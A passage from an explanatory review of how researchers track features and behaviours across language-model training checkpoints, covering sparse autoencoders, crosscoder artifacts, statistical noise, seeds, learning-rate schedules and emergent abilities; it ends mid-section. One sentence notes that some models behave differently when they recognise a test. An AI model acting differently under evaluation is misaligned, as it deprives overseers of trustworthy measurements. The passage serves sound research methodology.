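To see whether the carriers matter, Stecher and colleagues replaced the activations in all four layers with the SAEs' reconstructions, neutralised a whole group of features at once and measured how much the loss rose. They compared the carriers with two other groups of similar size. Features in the first were as broad as carriers, in the sense that many narrower features fired only where they did, but had shorter histories. Features in the second had no narrower features under them. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals:

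| Group neutralised | Rise in loss, 160M model | Rise in loss, 410M model |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Broad features with shorter histories | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Features with none under them | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

The ratio that Stecher and colleagues emphasise means little. In the smaller model, removing the carriers did about 91 times as much damage as removing the third group, but the third group's effect can't be distinguished from zero. The intervals for the first two groups also overlap. The evidence is stronger in the larger model, where removing the carriers did more than three times as much damage as removing equally broad features with shorter histories. The gap appeared again in every repeat with another seed. Ablating features one at a time, which is the standard test, showed no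 difference between broad and narrow features, so researchers using that test would have missed these results.

In the smaller model, the carriers that affected the loss most were the ones without a clear meaning. Of the 51 carriers, 32 had a reasonably clear meaning, such as words that open a sentence with a contrast, and neutralising all 32 raised the loss by 0.001. The other 19 mostly responded to garbled characters, fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean text, and bits of HTML. Neutralising them raised the loss by 0.91, although that estimate is very uncertain (0.06 to 2.55). This suggests that what Stecher and colleagues call a scaffold for the model's representations mostly handles the raw form of the text.

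They also found that firing patterns settled long before directions. At step 1,000, the carriers' firing patterns already correlated strongly with their final ones, but their directions were almost unrelated to their final directions. Replacing the carriers' directions in the final smaller model with those from step 1,000 raised the loss by 0.96, slightly more than neutralising the carriers did. Later layers evidently can't use a feature that points in its earlier direction.

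The stable firing in that finding is partly a result of the method, because a feature counts as a carrier only if its firing pattern matches from one checkpoint to the next. The definition does not restrict the feature's direction. Xu and colleagues' result is better evidence that directions settle later, because they judged meaning by reading texts and did not select features for stability.

A feature's firing pattern at step 1,000 partly predicts whether the feature will last. Stecher and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to six properties of that pattern. Given one future carrier and one other feature, the classifier ranked the carrier higher 80% of the time in the smaller model and 83% in the larger. But only 1.2% of features are carriers, and most of the features it ranked highest were not. Of the top 37 in the smaller model, 4 were carriers, which is nine times as many as guessing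 would find.

Matching can also fail for a whole layer. In the last layer of the smaller model, the number of active features fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000. This drop is weak evidence of how many features the model had lost, because the SAE had stopped describing the layer. By the end, replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction hurt the model more than replacing them with their average. Training the SAE on ten times as much data hardly changed the feature count. The model's validation loss kept falling throughout, though the layer did change: measurements that involve no SAE showed its largest activations shrinking by a factor of seven.

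The biggest limitation is the spacing of the checkpoints. With only one checkpoint between step 0 and step 10,000, "the first 1% of training" means "by the first checkpoint after the start", and a feature that formed at step 50 looks the same as one that formed at step 900. The models are also small, and both were trained on the same text.

### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder avoids matching altogether by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints together. It runs the same token through every checkpoint $c$, collects the activations $h^c$, and combines them into a single list of feature activations $f$:

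$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W_e^c h^c + b_e\Big), \qquad \hat{h}^c = W_d^c f + b_d^c$$

These are the equations of an ordinary SAE, except that each checkpoint has its own encoder weights $W_e^c$ and decoder weights $W_d^c$. Column $i$ of $W_d^c$, written $d_i^c$, is the vector that feature $i$ adds to the reconstruction at checkpoint $c$. Feature 412 therefore has one firing pattern across all checkpoints but a separate direction at each, so it can still be identified when its direction changes.

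Training minimises

$$\sum_c \|h^c - \hat{h}^c\|^2 + \lambda \sum_c \sum_i f_i \|d_i^c\|$$

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on every active feature, weighted by $\lambda$, that keeps the features sparse. It includes the decoder norm $\|d_i^c\|$ because training could otherwise make the penalty arbitrarily small by shrinking every $f_i$ and enlarging every $d_i^c$ by the same factor.

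The decoder norm can be used to measure a feature's strength because $f_i$ is the same at every checkpoint. If $f_i = 2$ and the norms at three checkpoints are 0, 0.5 and 3, the feature contributes vectors of length 0, 1 and 6. At a checkpoint where the model doesn't have the feature, any contribution increases the error and the penalty, so training pushes the norm towards zero.

To test this, Ge and colleagues trained a new probe for each feature in a small crosscoder at each checkpoint, to predict from the model's activations whether the feature was active. The probes' errors correlated with the decoder norms at −0.867 on average, so the probes tended to be more accurate where the norm was higher. This is a good check because each probe could use any direction, although the labels still came from the crosscoder.

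### When features form

Ge and colleagues trained their main crosscoders on 32 checkpoints from each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, using a middle layer and 800 million tokens of text. The dictionaries had 98,304 and 32,768 features respectively. Most features fell into two groups. Those in the first group existed at step 0, weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. Those in the second began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later times, some abruptly and some gradually.

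The loss falls quickly before step 1,000, although most features seem to start forming only around then. Ge and colleagues found that the model's predictions soon matched the frequencies of single tokens and pairs of tokens, and that the loss in this period approached the lowest value possible using only those frequencies. They suggest that models learn these coarse statistics first and form most of their features afterwards.

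The near-perpendicular directions before and after step 1,000 may be weak evidence of rotation, because they come from the second group, the features that only began to form at about that time. Before then, those features had very small decoder norms and contributed almost nothing, so their directions may have been mostly noise. Two unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. The later, slower rotation is more convincing because the features were strong by then, though their final directions still resembled those from just after step 1,000.

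Simple features tended to form first. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token mostly formed between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while features for continuing a repeated sequence mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000. That order makes sense because induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, build on information about previous tokens. To test the idea more widely, Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 random features from 1 to 5. The correlation between the ratings and when each feature peaked was only 0.31, so complexity accounts for less than 10% of the variation in timing.

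They also looked for the features that particular abilities depend on. For sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", features that detect plural nouns appeared before features that detect the end of the phrase between subject and verb. Each of three features for such phrases was the most important at some point in training. Removing a few dozen top features reliably broke performance. Keeping only those features was enough to restore it on most tasks, but not on the task of choosing between "John" and "Mary".

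Crosscoders can also be trained on weights instead of activations. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) trains them on the weights that turn a model's final activations into a score for each token, again at 32 checkpoints, for three Pythia models and OLMo 2. This method needs no sample of text because the model's fixed vocabulary supplies the list of inputs.

### When the model uses a feature

A high decoder norm shows that a feature is strong, not that the model needs it for a given task. Bayazit and colleagues therefore measured each feature's effect on subject–verb agreement. They took a sentence in which one next token is right and another is wrong, and computed

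$$m = \log p(\text{wrong}) - \log p(\text{right})$$

The feature's indirect effect is the change in $m$ when its activation is set to zero. If removing the feature makes the wrong verb more likely, the effect is positive. Removing all 16,384 features one at a time would be slow, so the effects were estimated from gradients.

The relative indirect effect then divides a feature's effect at one checkpoint by its total over all the checkpoints in the comparison:

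$$\text{RelIE}_i^c = \frac{|\text{IE}_i^c|}{\sum_k |\text{IE}_i^k|}$$

For three checkpoints, this gives three shares that add up to 1. Bayazit and colleagues compared checkpoints of the billion-parameter Pythia model from about 1 billion tokens, 4 billion tokens and the end of training. A feature for the fragment "-ans", as in "vans", had shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15. A feature for plural nouns that describe people had 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30, and one for prepositions had 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99.

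These examples fit their general finding that the model first relied on particular tokens and later on grammatical classes. Most of the features that were important at 4 billion tokens were still important at the end of training, but some mattered at only one of the two checkpoints. Accuracy was about the same at both, so accuracy alone would have suggested that the model had finished learning agreement by 4 billion tokens.

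In the multilingual BLOOM model, many early features worked for only one language. Between 55 and 341 billion training tokens, the ten most important features for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese came to overlap much more, again with little change in accuracy. Hindi shared few features with the other languages, and most of the shared ones responded to punctuation or brackets.

The shares omit the size and sign of a feature's effects. Effects of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 give the same shares as effects ten times as large, though a minimum threshold removed the weakest features. A feature that helped at one checkpoint and did equal harm at another gets equal shares, as if its role had not changed. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that gradient estimates don't strictly establish causation, that labelling features involves judgment, and that the choice of checkpoints can affect the conclusions.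 With three checkpoints, a feature that was important only at 50 billion tokens would probably not appear.

### Features in untrained networks and features that depend on the seed

Three of these studies found features at step 0, before any training. An untrained transformer gives each token its own random vector, and its random layers preserve much of that vector. All occurrences of "century" therefore produce similar activations, and an SAE will find a "century" feature. That feature reflects the input text rather than anything learned in training.

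Features that group different tokens together are better evidence of learning, because nothing in an untrained network links those tokens. Xu and colleagues describe a feature that responds to "utilize", "utilized" and "utilizing". At the start of training, the activations for such variants often form separate clusters, which come together only gradually.

The dictionary's random seed can also cause false discoveries. Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features, as Xu and colleagues note from earlier work. A researcher who matches separate dictionaries across checkpoints will therefore count some features as new when only the seed differs. Training two SAEs at one checkpoint and matching them would show how often this happens. Stecher and colleagues found similar numbers of carriers (within 12%) when they used other seeds in repeat runs, but the carriers may have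 been different features.

Crosscoders need the same test. Bayazit and colleagues found that theirs reconstructed activations consistently well across three seeds, but crosscoders can learn different features and still reconstruct well. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests this more directly by training crosscoders from three seeds and counting how many active features in each have a counterpart in the others. A counterpart is a feature whose decoder vector has a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the original's.

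### When a crosscoder labels an old feature as new

A feature whose decoder norm is near zero at an early checkpoint and large at a later one appears to have formed between them. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared a base model with its chat version and showed that the standard crosscoder loss can produce this pattern even for features present in both. The same loss is used to compare pretraining checkpoints.

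The first cause is shrinkage. Suppose a feature has a true strength of $a$ at some checkpoint, and hold its activation at 1. The crosscoder picks the norm $d$ that minimises $(a - d)^2 + \lambda d$, which is

$$d = \max(0,\ a - \lambda/2)$$

With $\lambda = 0.4$, true strengths of 0.1, 0.15, 0.3 and 1 give norms of 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.8. The feature was present at all four checkpoints, but the curve shows it appearing at the third. The error delays the apparent start of a feature and makes gradual growth look more sudden.

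The second cause, which Minder and colleagues call latent decoupling, is that the loss is no lower when the checkpoints share a feature. A crosscoder can represent a concept present at both checkpoints with one shared feature, at a penalty of $f(\|d^1\| + \|d^2\|)$, or with a separate feature for each checkpoint, at the same total penalty, $f\|d^1\| + f\|d^2\|$. If it uses separate features, the researcher sees one feature disappear and another form, though the model did not change. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

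To detect both errors, they take a feature that seems exclusive to the later model and measure how much of its direction is present in the earlier one. They find the scale $\beta$ that best fits $\beta f_i d_i^{\text{late}}$ to the earlier model's activations, do the same for the later model, and divide the earlier model's scale by the later model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the later model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. By this test, most of the 3,176 features that a standard crosscoder had labelled as exclusive to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B were not exclusive to it.

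Minder and colleagues addressed this problem with a loss called BatchTopK. It drops the penalty on norms, so nothing shrinks a weak feature to zero. Instead, it keeps only a fixed number of the strongest feature activations in each batch, so two duplicates use up two places where one shared feature would need only one. Most of the exclusive features found with this loss passed the test. Adding the more exclusive half of the top-ranked features to the base model's activations also brought its predictions near the start of an answer 50% closer to the chat model's, compared with 6% for the other half. For the standard crosscoder, ranking features by their norms made no such difference.

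This matters for the pretraining studies because the loss that Bayazit and colleagues give has the standard form. If that loss shrinks a feature's decoder vector to zero at an early checkpoint, the feature's indirect effect there is also zero, so the relative indirect effect has the same error. Ge and colleagues used a different penalty, which is weaker for strong activations, but they still found one concept split over time. Three features in their largest dictionary all responded to long repeated passages, and each existed only during a different part of training. Larger dictionaries split the concept into more pieces. Splitting was rare and mostly affected features that are active very often. Searching for features with similar directions at different checkpoints can reveal it, as it did here.

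A third error comes from the limited size of the dictionary. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, preliminary work by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. A shared feature reduces the reconstruction error in two models at once, so an exclusive one has to cover more to reduce the total error as much. In artificial data, the effect appeared with 700 true features and 1,024 places in the dictionary, but not with 450 true features and 4,096 places.

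They reserved about 4% of the dictionary for features that both models must share and penalized these features much less, and the features exclusive to one model became easier to interpret. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses the same design but reserves 10%. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) proposes another variant for models that differ only by narrow fine-tuning.

### What the repairs leave unsolved

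These repairs are designed for two closely related models, and some would work less well across a long stretch of pretraining. The reserved features in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* must have the same direction in both models, so a feature that rotated between checkpoints couldn't be one of them. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues mention an alternative that would allow rotation, in which the models share only the norm.

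The ratio test has a similar weakness because it checks the earlier activations only for the later direction. If a feature existed early but had a different direction, the ratio is near 0 and the feature is counted as new. The probes that Ge and colleagues used would be a better check, because they can detect the feature's firing pattern in any direction. If a probe can predict from the early activations where the feature will be active, the information was already there.

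Even that doesn't settle what counts as the same feature. A crosscoder gives each feature one firing pattern for all checkpoints, so it can represent a change in the feature's direction but not in its meaning. If a feature first responds to "firm" in every sense and later only to companies, the crosscoder has to blend the two patterns or use two features. Minder and colleagues say that their method can't distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one that now responds to different inputs. In Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' artificial data, features that were active on different inputs in the two models came out as exclusive to one model or the other.

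A crosscoder's features also miss some of the change between models. Over whole answers, the part of the activations that Minder and colleagues' crosscoders failed to reconstruct contained at least as much of the difference between the base and chat models as the features did. A crosscoder's failure to find a new feature between two checkpoints is therefore weak evidence that the model learned nothing new.

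## How can a real change be told from noise, the training schedule or a change in the measure?

A crosscoder can make an old feature look new, but many false changes have simpler causes. Two checkpoints can get different scores because the researcher used too few prompts, because scores fluctuate from step to step, or because the learning rate fell between the checkpoints. The score may also measure something different at the later checkpoint. A researcher can test for each of these causes.

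### Too few responses

Suppose a researcher gives 100 prompts to each of two checkpoints and counts how often the model flatters the user. It happens in 4 responses from the earlier checkpoint and 8 from the later one, so the rate seems to have doubled. For two independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.04 \times 0.96}{100} + \frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{100}} \approx 0.033$$

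The gap of 0.04 is about 1.2 standard errors, well below the usual threshold of 1.96. If the true rate were 6% at both checkpoints, a gap of four or more responses in either direction would appear in about 30% of such comparisons.

This result doesn't show that the rate stayed the same. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 2.6 percentage points to a rise of 10.6, so the test was too small to show whether the rate changed. For an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 4% to 8%, the researcher would need about 550 responses from each checkpoint.

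Giving both checkpoints the same prompts can help, because the researcher can then measure the change on each prompt. Suppose the 4 prompts that produced flattery at the earlier checkpoint did so again at the later one, along with 4 new ones. The standard error of the average change is then only about 0.020, so the gap is 2.0 standard errors and looks significant. But only four prompts changed, and if each change had been equally likely to go either way, all four would still have changed in the same direction one time in eight.

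The formula fails here because it relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of large samples follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the model's true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson score interval, an older formula designed for proportions.

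The standard formula and the Wilson interval differ most for rare behaviours. If a checkpoint shows a behaviour in 0 of 100 responses, the standard formula gives an error of zero, as if the behaviour were certain never to happen. The Wilson interval runs from 0 to 3.7%. Bowyer and colleagues also found that small tests with clustered questions, such as several about one passage, need special treatment. Ten responses to each of ten prompts are therefore much weaker evidence than one response to each of a hundred prompts.

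### Searching for the largest change

The crosscoders that Bayazit and colleagues trained had 16,384 features. If a researcher tests every feature for a change between two checkpoints at the usual 5% level, about 820 will appear to have changed even if none has. The largest change will look especially convincing, because with independent, bell-shaped errors, the largest of 16,384 chance differences is typically about 4.1 standard errors. The same problem affects a search for the step where a curve jumps. Each Pythia model has 153 gaps between neighbouring checkpoints, and about 8 would appear to contain a jump by chance.

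*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis did not correct for the number of spots tested in the brain, and it found some that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The paper shows the same problem in a randomly weighted version of BERT, an older language model. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, several of the main directions in the model's activations correlated "significantly" with whether the review was positive.

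The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 16,384 features, a threshold of 0.05 becomes about 0.000003, and a change must reach roughly 4.7 standard errors to count as significant. The correction makes even one false discovery unlikely, but it misses many real changes.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

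$$p_{(k)} \le 0.05 \times \frac{k}{m}$$

and reports the first $k$ features. On average, no more than about 5% of the reported features will then be false discoveries, provided the tests are independent. Ashoff and Rodu use a stricter version that remains valid when tests depend on one another, as tests on neighbouring checkpoints usually do.

Neither correction corrects for bias in the measured size of the change. The feature with the largest measured change probably ranked first partly because of noise, so its measured change will tend to be too big even if the change is real. Measuring that feature again on new texts removes this bias.

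### Fluctuation from step to step

More prompts give a better estimate of how a particular checkpoint behaves, but no number of prompts will remove the variation in behaviour from one checkpoint to the next.

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested the last 30 checkpoints of a billion-parameter model on ARC Challenge, a set of difficult science questions. Accuracy varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points. The questions were the same every time, so the variation came from changes in the model.

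They define a benchmark's noise as the standard deviation of the scores at the last $n$ checkpoints, divided by their mean:

$$\text{noise} = \frac{1}{\bar{m}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - \bar{m})^2}$$

Here $m_i$ is the score at checkpoint $i$ and $\bar{m}$ is the average score. This estimate requires no extra training. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, five checkpoints were enough for a rough estimate on almost every benchmark, and twenty usually came within 20% of the estimate from all 30.

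Thirty values from a bell curve usually span about four standard deviations, so the range on ARC Challenge implies a standard deviation of around 0.4 points. The difference between two single checkpoints then has a standard deviation of about 0.6, so a gap of one point could well be noise. Averaging five neighbouring checkpoints on each side of the comparison reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 0.27, if their fluctuations are independent. A gap of one point would then be good evidence of a change.

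Heineman and colleagues also tested whether averaging helps when small models trained on 25 different datasets are used to predict which of two datasets would produce the better billion-parameter model. On the average of 30 benchmarks, using the mean score of several final checkpoints raised the share of correct predictions from 68.9% to 71.3%. The gain is modest, but it requires only some extra evaluation.

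Changing the measure often helps more. When two answers are almost tied, a slight shift in their probabilities can flip accuracy on a question. The probability of the correct answer changes smoothly. Scoring models by its negative logarithm, divided by the length of the answer, raised the signal-to-noise ratio (the spread of scores between models divided by the noise) from 1.9 to 88.6 on a set of competition mathematics problems. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the ratio rose only from 11.8 to 14.9.

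A larger benchmark can be noisier from checkpoint to checkpoint than a smaller one. A set of about 30,000 machine-written questions had more of this noise than 300 questions from ARC Easy.

In the middle of training, scores may be rising steadily, and the formula would count the rise as noise unless the researcher subtracts the trend first. The learning rate is also higher than at the end, so noise measured from the last few checkpoints probably understates the noise in the middle. It is better to estimate the noise from checkpoints near the ones being compared.

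### What ten runs show that one cannot

A change can be much larger than the step-to-step noise and still occur in only one training run. Heineman and colleagues trained ten models with different initial weights and another ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more from step to step also tended to vary more between runs. Step-to-step noise is therefore a good guide to which benchmarks are unreliable, but not to whether a particular change would happen again in another run.

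PolyPythias is better suited to that question. Together with the original models, it gives ten runs at each of five sizes. Van der Wal and colleagues tested these models on multiple-choice questions throughout training and found that accuracy followed much the same course in nearly every run. It improved most after step 1,000. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000 it fell at every size except the largest, and most in the smallest models. The researchers link the fall to earlier findings that a small model's activations are too narrow for its large vocabulary. Because the fall recurred across seeds, it can't be an accident of one run.

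Individual answers were much less consistent. To compare them, they used Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement between each run and the run with seed 0 peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then settled near 0.5 from about step 10,000 onward. If a question has four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs choose the same answer 62.5% of the time. Two models with the same accuracy could therefore disagree on more than a third of the questions. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models all started with the same wrong answers, so the early peak probably isn't a sign of shared knowledge.

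They also looked for shared phases in the weights. For each checkpoint they computed statistics such as norms and variances, then fitted a hidden Markov model, which sorted the sequence of measurements into five states. In the 160-million-parameter models, the state changed at around steps 2,000, 18,000, 61,000 and 100,000, with a standard deviation between runs of at most 1,600 steps. The timing is therefore very repeatable, although the method doesn't show what the model learned at each change.

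Two runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model, had accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. They were also the only runs whose training loss spiked. Long before their accuracy suffered, their weights began to follow a different path from those of the other runs, skipping one state and later returning to earlier ones.

This wasn't much use as an early warning. Van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict final accuracy from the sequence of states. With the whole run, the states accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy among the ten largest models. Most of that variation came from the two bad runs, so the fit mainly shows that the states can separate two unstable runs from eight stable ones.

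A researcher with only one run can describe what happened in that run, but needs more runs to support a claim about models of this kind. At 410 million parameters, two of ten runs were unstable, which is compatible with a true rate of instability anywhere from about 6% to 51%. Someone who had studied only seed 4 might have reported a collapse in accuracy as a normal stage of training. PolyPythias gives reason to expect the broad timing of learning to carry over between seeds, at least in small models, but little reason to expect the same of a model's answer to a particular question.

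Repeated runs also have a limitation, because all ten runs at each size used the same collection of text and the same hyperparameters, including the learning-rate schedule. Any change the schedule causes will appear at the same step in every run and look like a general pattern of development.

### The learning rate and the data

Lowering the learning rate reduces the loss even if the model sees no new kind of data. Each batch gives only a noisy estimate of the best direction, so the weights keep bouncing around the bottom of a valley in the loss. A lower learning rate makes each step smaller, which keeps the weights closer to the bottom.

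A model with one weight shows how this works. Let the loss be $\frac{1}{2}w^2$, with its minimum at zero, and let each step be

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta(w + \xi)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\xi$ is random noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. After many steps the weight has an average of zero and a variance of $\eta/(2-\eta)$, so the average loss is

$$\frac{\eta}{2(2-\eta)} \approx \frac{\eta}{4}$$

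With a learning rate of 0.1 the average loss is 0.026, and with 0.01 it is 0.0025. Cutting the rate tenfold removes about 90% of the loss, although the model contains no more information about where the minimum is. Real models have billions of weights and usually train with Adam, so the exact formula doesn't apply, but the direction of the effect is the same.

A low learning rate throughout training would avoid this extra loss, but progress would be very slow along the shallow directions, where each step reduces the loss only a little. Developers therefore keep the rate high for much of training and lower it towards the end.

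A checkpoint from the middle of a run differs from the final checkpoint of a shorter run. Halfway through its training, a Pythia model has been trained on about 150 billion tokens, and its learning rate is still around half of the maximum. If the run had been planned for 150 billion tokens, the learning rate would already have come down by that point, and the model would probably have a lower loss and steadier activations. Comparing the halfway checkpoint with the final one therefore mixes the effect of the extra text with the effect of the schedule.

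The schedule also affects internal measures. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the directions that their probes used at consecutive checkpoints. The angle between them rose until about step 1,000, stayed high until about step 10,000 and then fell to around 20 degrees, roughly following the learning rate. A lower learning rate means smaller steps, which would reduce the angle whether or not the model's representations had matured. The study can't separate the two explanations because every run used the same schedule.

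OLMo 2's mid-training uses a different mixture of data from pretraining while the learning rate falls to zero. If a checkpoint from the end of mid-training does better at mathematics than the last one from pretraining, either the new data or the lower rate could be responsible. For the billion-parameter model, the Allen Institute also ran mid-training three times from the same starting point and averaged the resulting models.

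Ashoff and Rodu compared 15 checkpoints from each of these stages, using example sentences for words with many meanings, such as "break" and "run". During pretraining, the arrangement of the activations moved away from that of the untrained model, but not consistently from one checkpoint to the next. The pattern was clearer in mid-training. They say this is because pretraining explores a broad domain, while mid-training is more focused.

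That may be right, but the falling learning rate would also produce a clearer pattern, because it reduces the bouncing. The two sets of checkpoints differ in other ways too. The pretraining checkpoints were spread over a much longer stretch of training, and Ashoff and Rodu compared them with the untrained model, but compared the mid-training checkpoints with the model at the end of pretraining. The pattern appeared in all three mid-training runs, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. But their agreement doesn't help to separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the data, because all three had the same schedule.

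A direct test would be to continue training from the last pretraining checkpoint on the old data, lowering the learning rate just as in the original run. Any change that also appears in this run can occur without the new data. A researcher who can't train the model can at least plot the learning rate and the data stages under every curve, and compare checkpoints from a stretch where neither changes much. In OLMo 3 that means staying within one of three stages, which Shirin Abkenar and colleagues describe as language acquisition, reasoning acquisition and an extension to longer texts.

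### When the score changes its meaning

Even a large, repeatable change in a score can be misleading if the score reflects different things at the two checkpoints. Psychologists who compare test results between groups of people call the condition they need measurement invariance. For checkpoints, it means that two models with the same amount of an ability should tend to get the same score, whatever stage of training they come from:

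$$P(\text{score} \mid \text{ability}, \text{checkpoint}) = P(\text{score} \mid \text{ability})$$

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that a simple probe on a version of BERT with random weights could predict, better than chance, whether a film review was positive. The network had learned nothing, but the average of the random vectors for a review's words still carries information about which words it contains, and a probe can learn that reviews containing "awful" are usually negative. Later in training, the model may represent the opinion itself, so that "not awful at all" is treated as praise. The probe's score would then reflect vocabulary at the early checkpoint and opinion at the later one, though on ordinary reviews the two scores might differ by only a few points.

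Fitting a new probe at each checkpoint doesn't solve this, since each probe will use whatever works best at that checkpoint. Comparing its score with the score at step 0, as van der Wal and colleagues did, shows how much a probe can get from the words alone. To find out what the later probe relies on, the researcher needs sentences for which the two explanations predict different results. If accuracy on negated sentences goes from 30% to 80% while the overall score barely moves, the probe now measures something different.

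The format of a test prompt can also make a score jump. A multiple-choice test usually labels the options A, B, C and D and asks for a letter. Heineman and colleagues found that models with up to a billion parameters scored no better than chance in this format, so they also used a second one, which compares the probabilities the model gives to the text of each option. Suppose a model's score with letters stays at 25% for most of training and then jumps to 60%. The model may have just acquired the knowledge, or it may have known the answers for a long time and only just learned to answer with a letter. If its score in the second format rose much earlier, the jump came from learning the letter format.

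Adapting a test to weak models can change what it measures. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues wanted to use a creativity test that asks for words with very different meanings, but early checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo 3 could hardly follow the instruction. So they put ten words in the prompt and measured the probability of each group of three. The probabilities of all 120 possible groups rose during training. The models had mostly learned to repeat words from the prompt, so the rise was not good evidence of growing creativity. At the end of training, the ten groups with the most varied meanings had just under a tenth of the total probability, close to the 8% they would have if every group were equally likely.

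Post-training makes such problems more likely, because it changes how a model responds to instructions in general, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Reading a sample of responses from both checkpoints takes little effort and catches many of these failures.

### Controls for a sound comparison

To find out whether flattery really rose from 4% to 8%, the researcher could take these steps:

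1. **Fix the plan first.** Choose the behaviour, the scoring rules and the checkpoints before seeing any results. If flattery was the most striking of 50 behaviours, correct for all 50 and test it again on new prompts.
2. **Use neighbouring checkpoints.** Take five around each of the two original ones and divide the same 550 prompts among the five on each side, so that each checkpoint gets 110. At a true rate of 4%, sampling alone would give the five earlier scores a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. If they vary much more than that, the model itself is fluctuating, and adding checkpoints will help more than adding prompts.
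3. **Repeat the comparison with other seeds.** If there are none, limit the claim to this run.
4. **Check the schedule and the data.** If the learning rate or the data mixture changed between the two checkpoints, look for a pair where it didn't, or continue training from the earlier checkpoint and change only one of them.
5. **Vary the measure.** Word the prompts in several ways, and check by hand that the scoring is equally accurate at both checkpoints. A scorer that misses clumsy flattery from the earlier model would create a rise from nothing.
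6. **Run the same analysis where there is nothing to find.** For an internal measure, this could mean an untrained model or shuffled labels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that 20 random repeats are enough for a basic test. If the real result beats all 20, the p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05.

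## When behaviour changes suddenly, did the inside change suddenly, and did it change first?

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly. A model fails nearly every problem of some kind at one checkpoint and solves most of them a few checkpoints later. If the jump is too large to be noise and neither the learning rate nor the data changed, the model's internals may have changed suddenly too, or they may have improved steadily for a long time without its score rising. Detecting steady internal progress would be useful because it might let researchers anticipate an ability before the model shows it.

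### Jumps that come from the score

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its score is $p^{10}$:

| Accuracy per token | Share of answers fully correct |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 adds only 0.11 to the score, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 adds 0.49. A small test makes the contrast sharper because, with 100 questions and a per-token accuracy of 0.5, the measured score would be exactly zero about 91% of the time.

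This arithmetic is central to a debate about models of different sizes. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the sharp improvement comes mainly from the researcher's choice of score. They rescored four GPT-3 models' answers to arithmetic problems. When answers had four or five digits, the share of fully correct answers jumped with model size, but token edit distance, roughly the number of wrong tokens, improved smoothly on the same answers. When they generated more test problems, even the smaller models scored above chance.

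They also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, where over 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified appeared under just two scores, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. That figure would be more informative if we knew what share of all BIG-Bench results use those two scores. In a more direct test on another model family, LaMDA, the jumps in multiple-choice accuracy disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities and so gives partial credit.

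Schaeffer and colleagues compared separately trained models, but the same arithmetic applies to the checkpoints of one model. The jump in the all-or-nothing score is still real. Someone who needs a ten-digit phone number has no use for nine correct digits, so the model becomes useful rather suddenly. But the jump doesn't show that something inside the model changed equally suddenly.

### Jumps that come from the axis

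Researchers often plot training steps on a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase takes up the same width. Suppose a score approaches its maximum exponentially:

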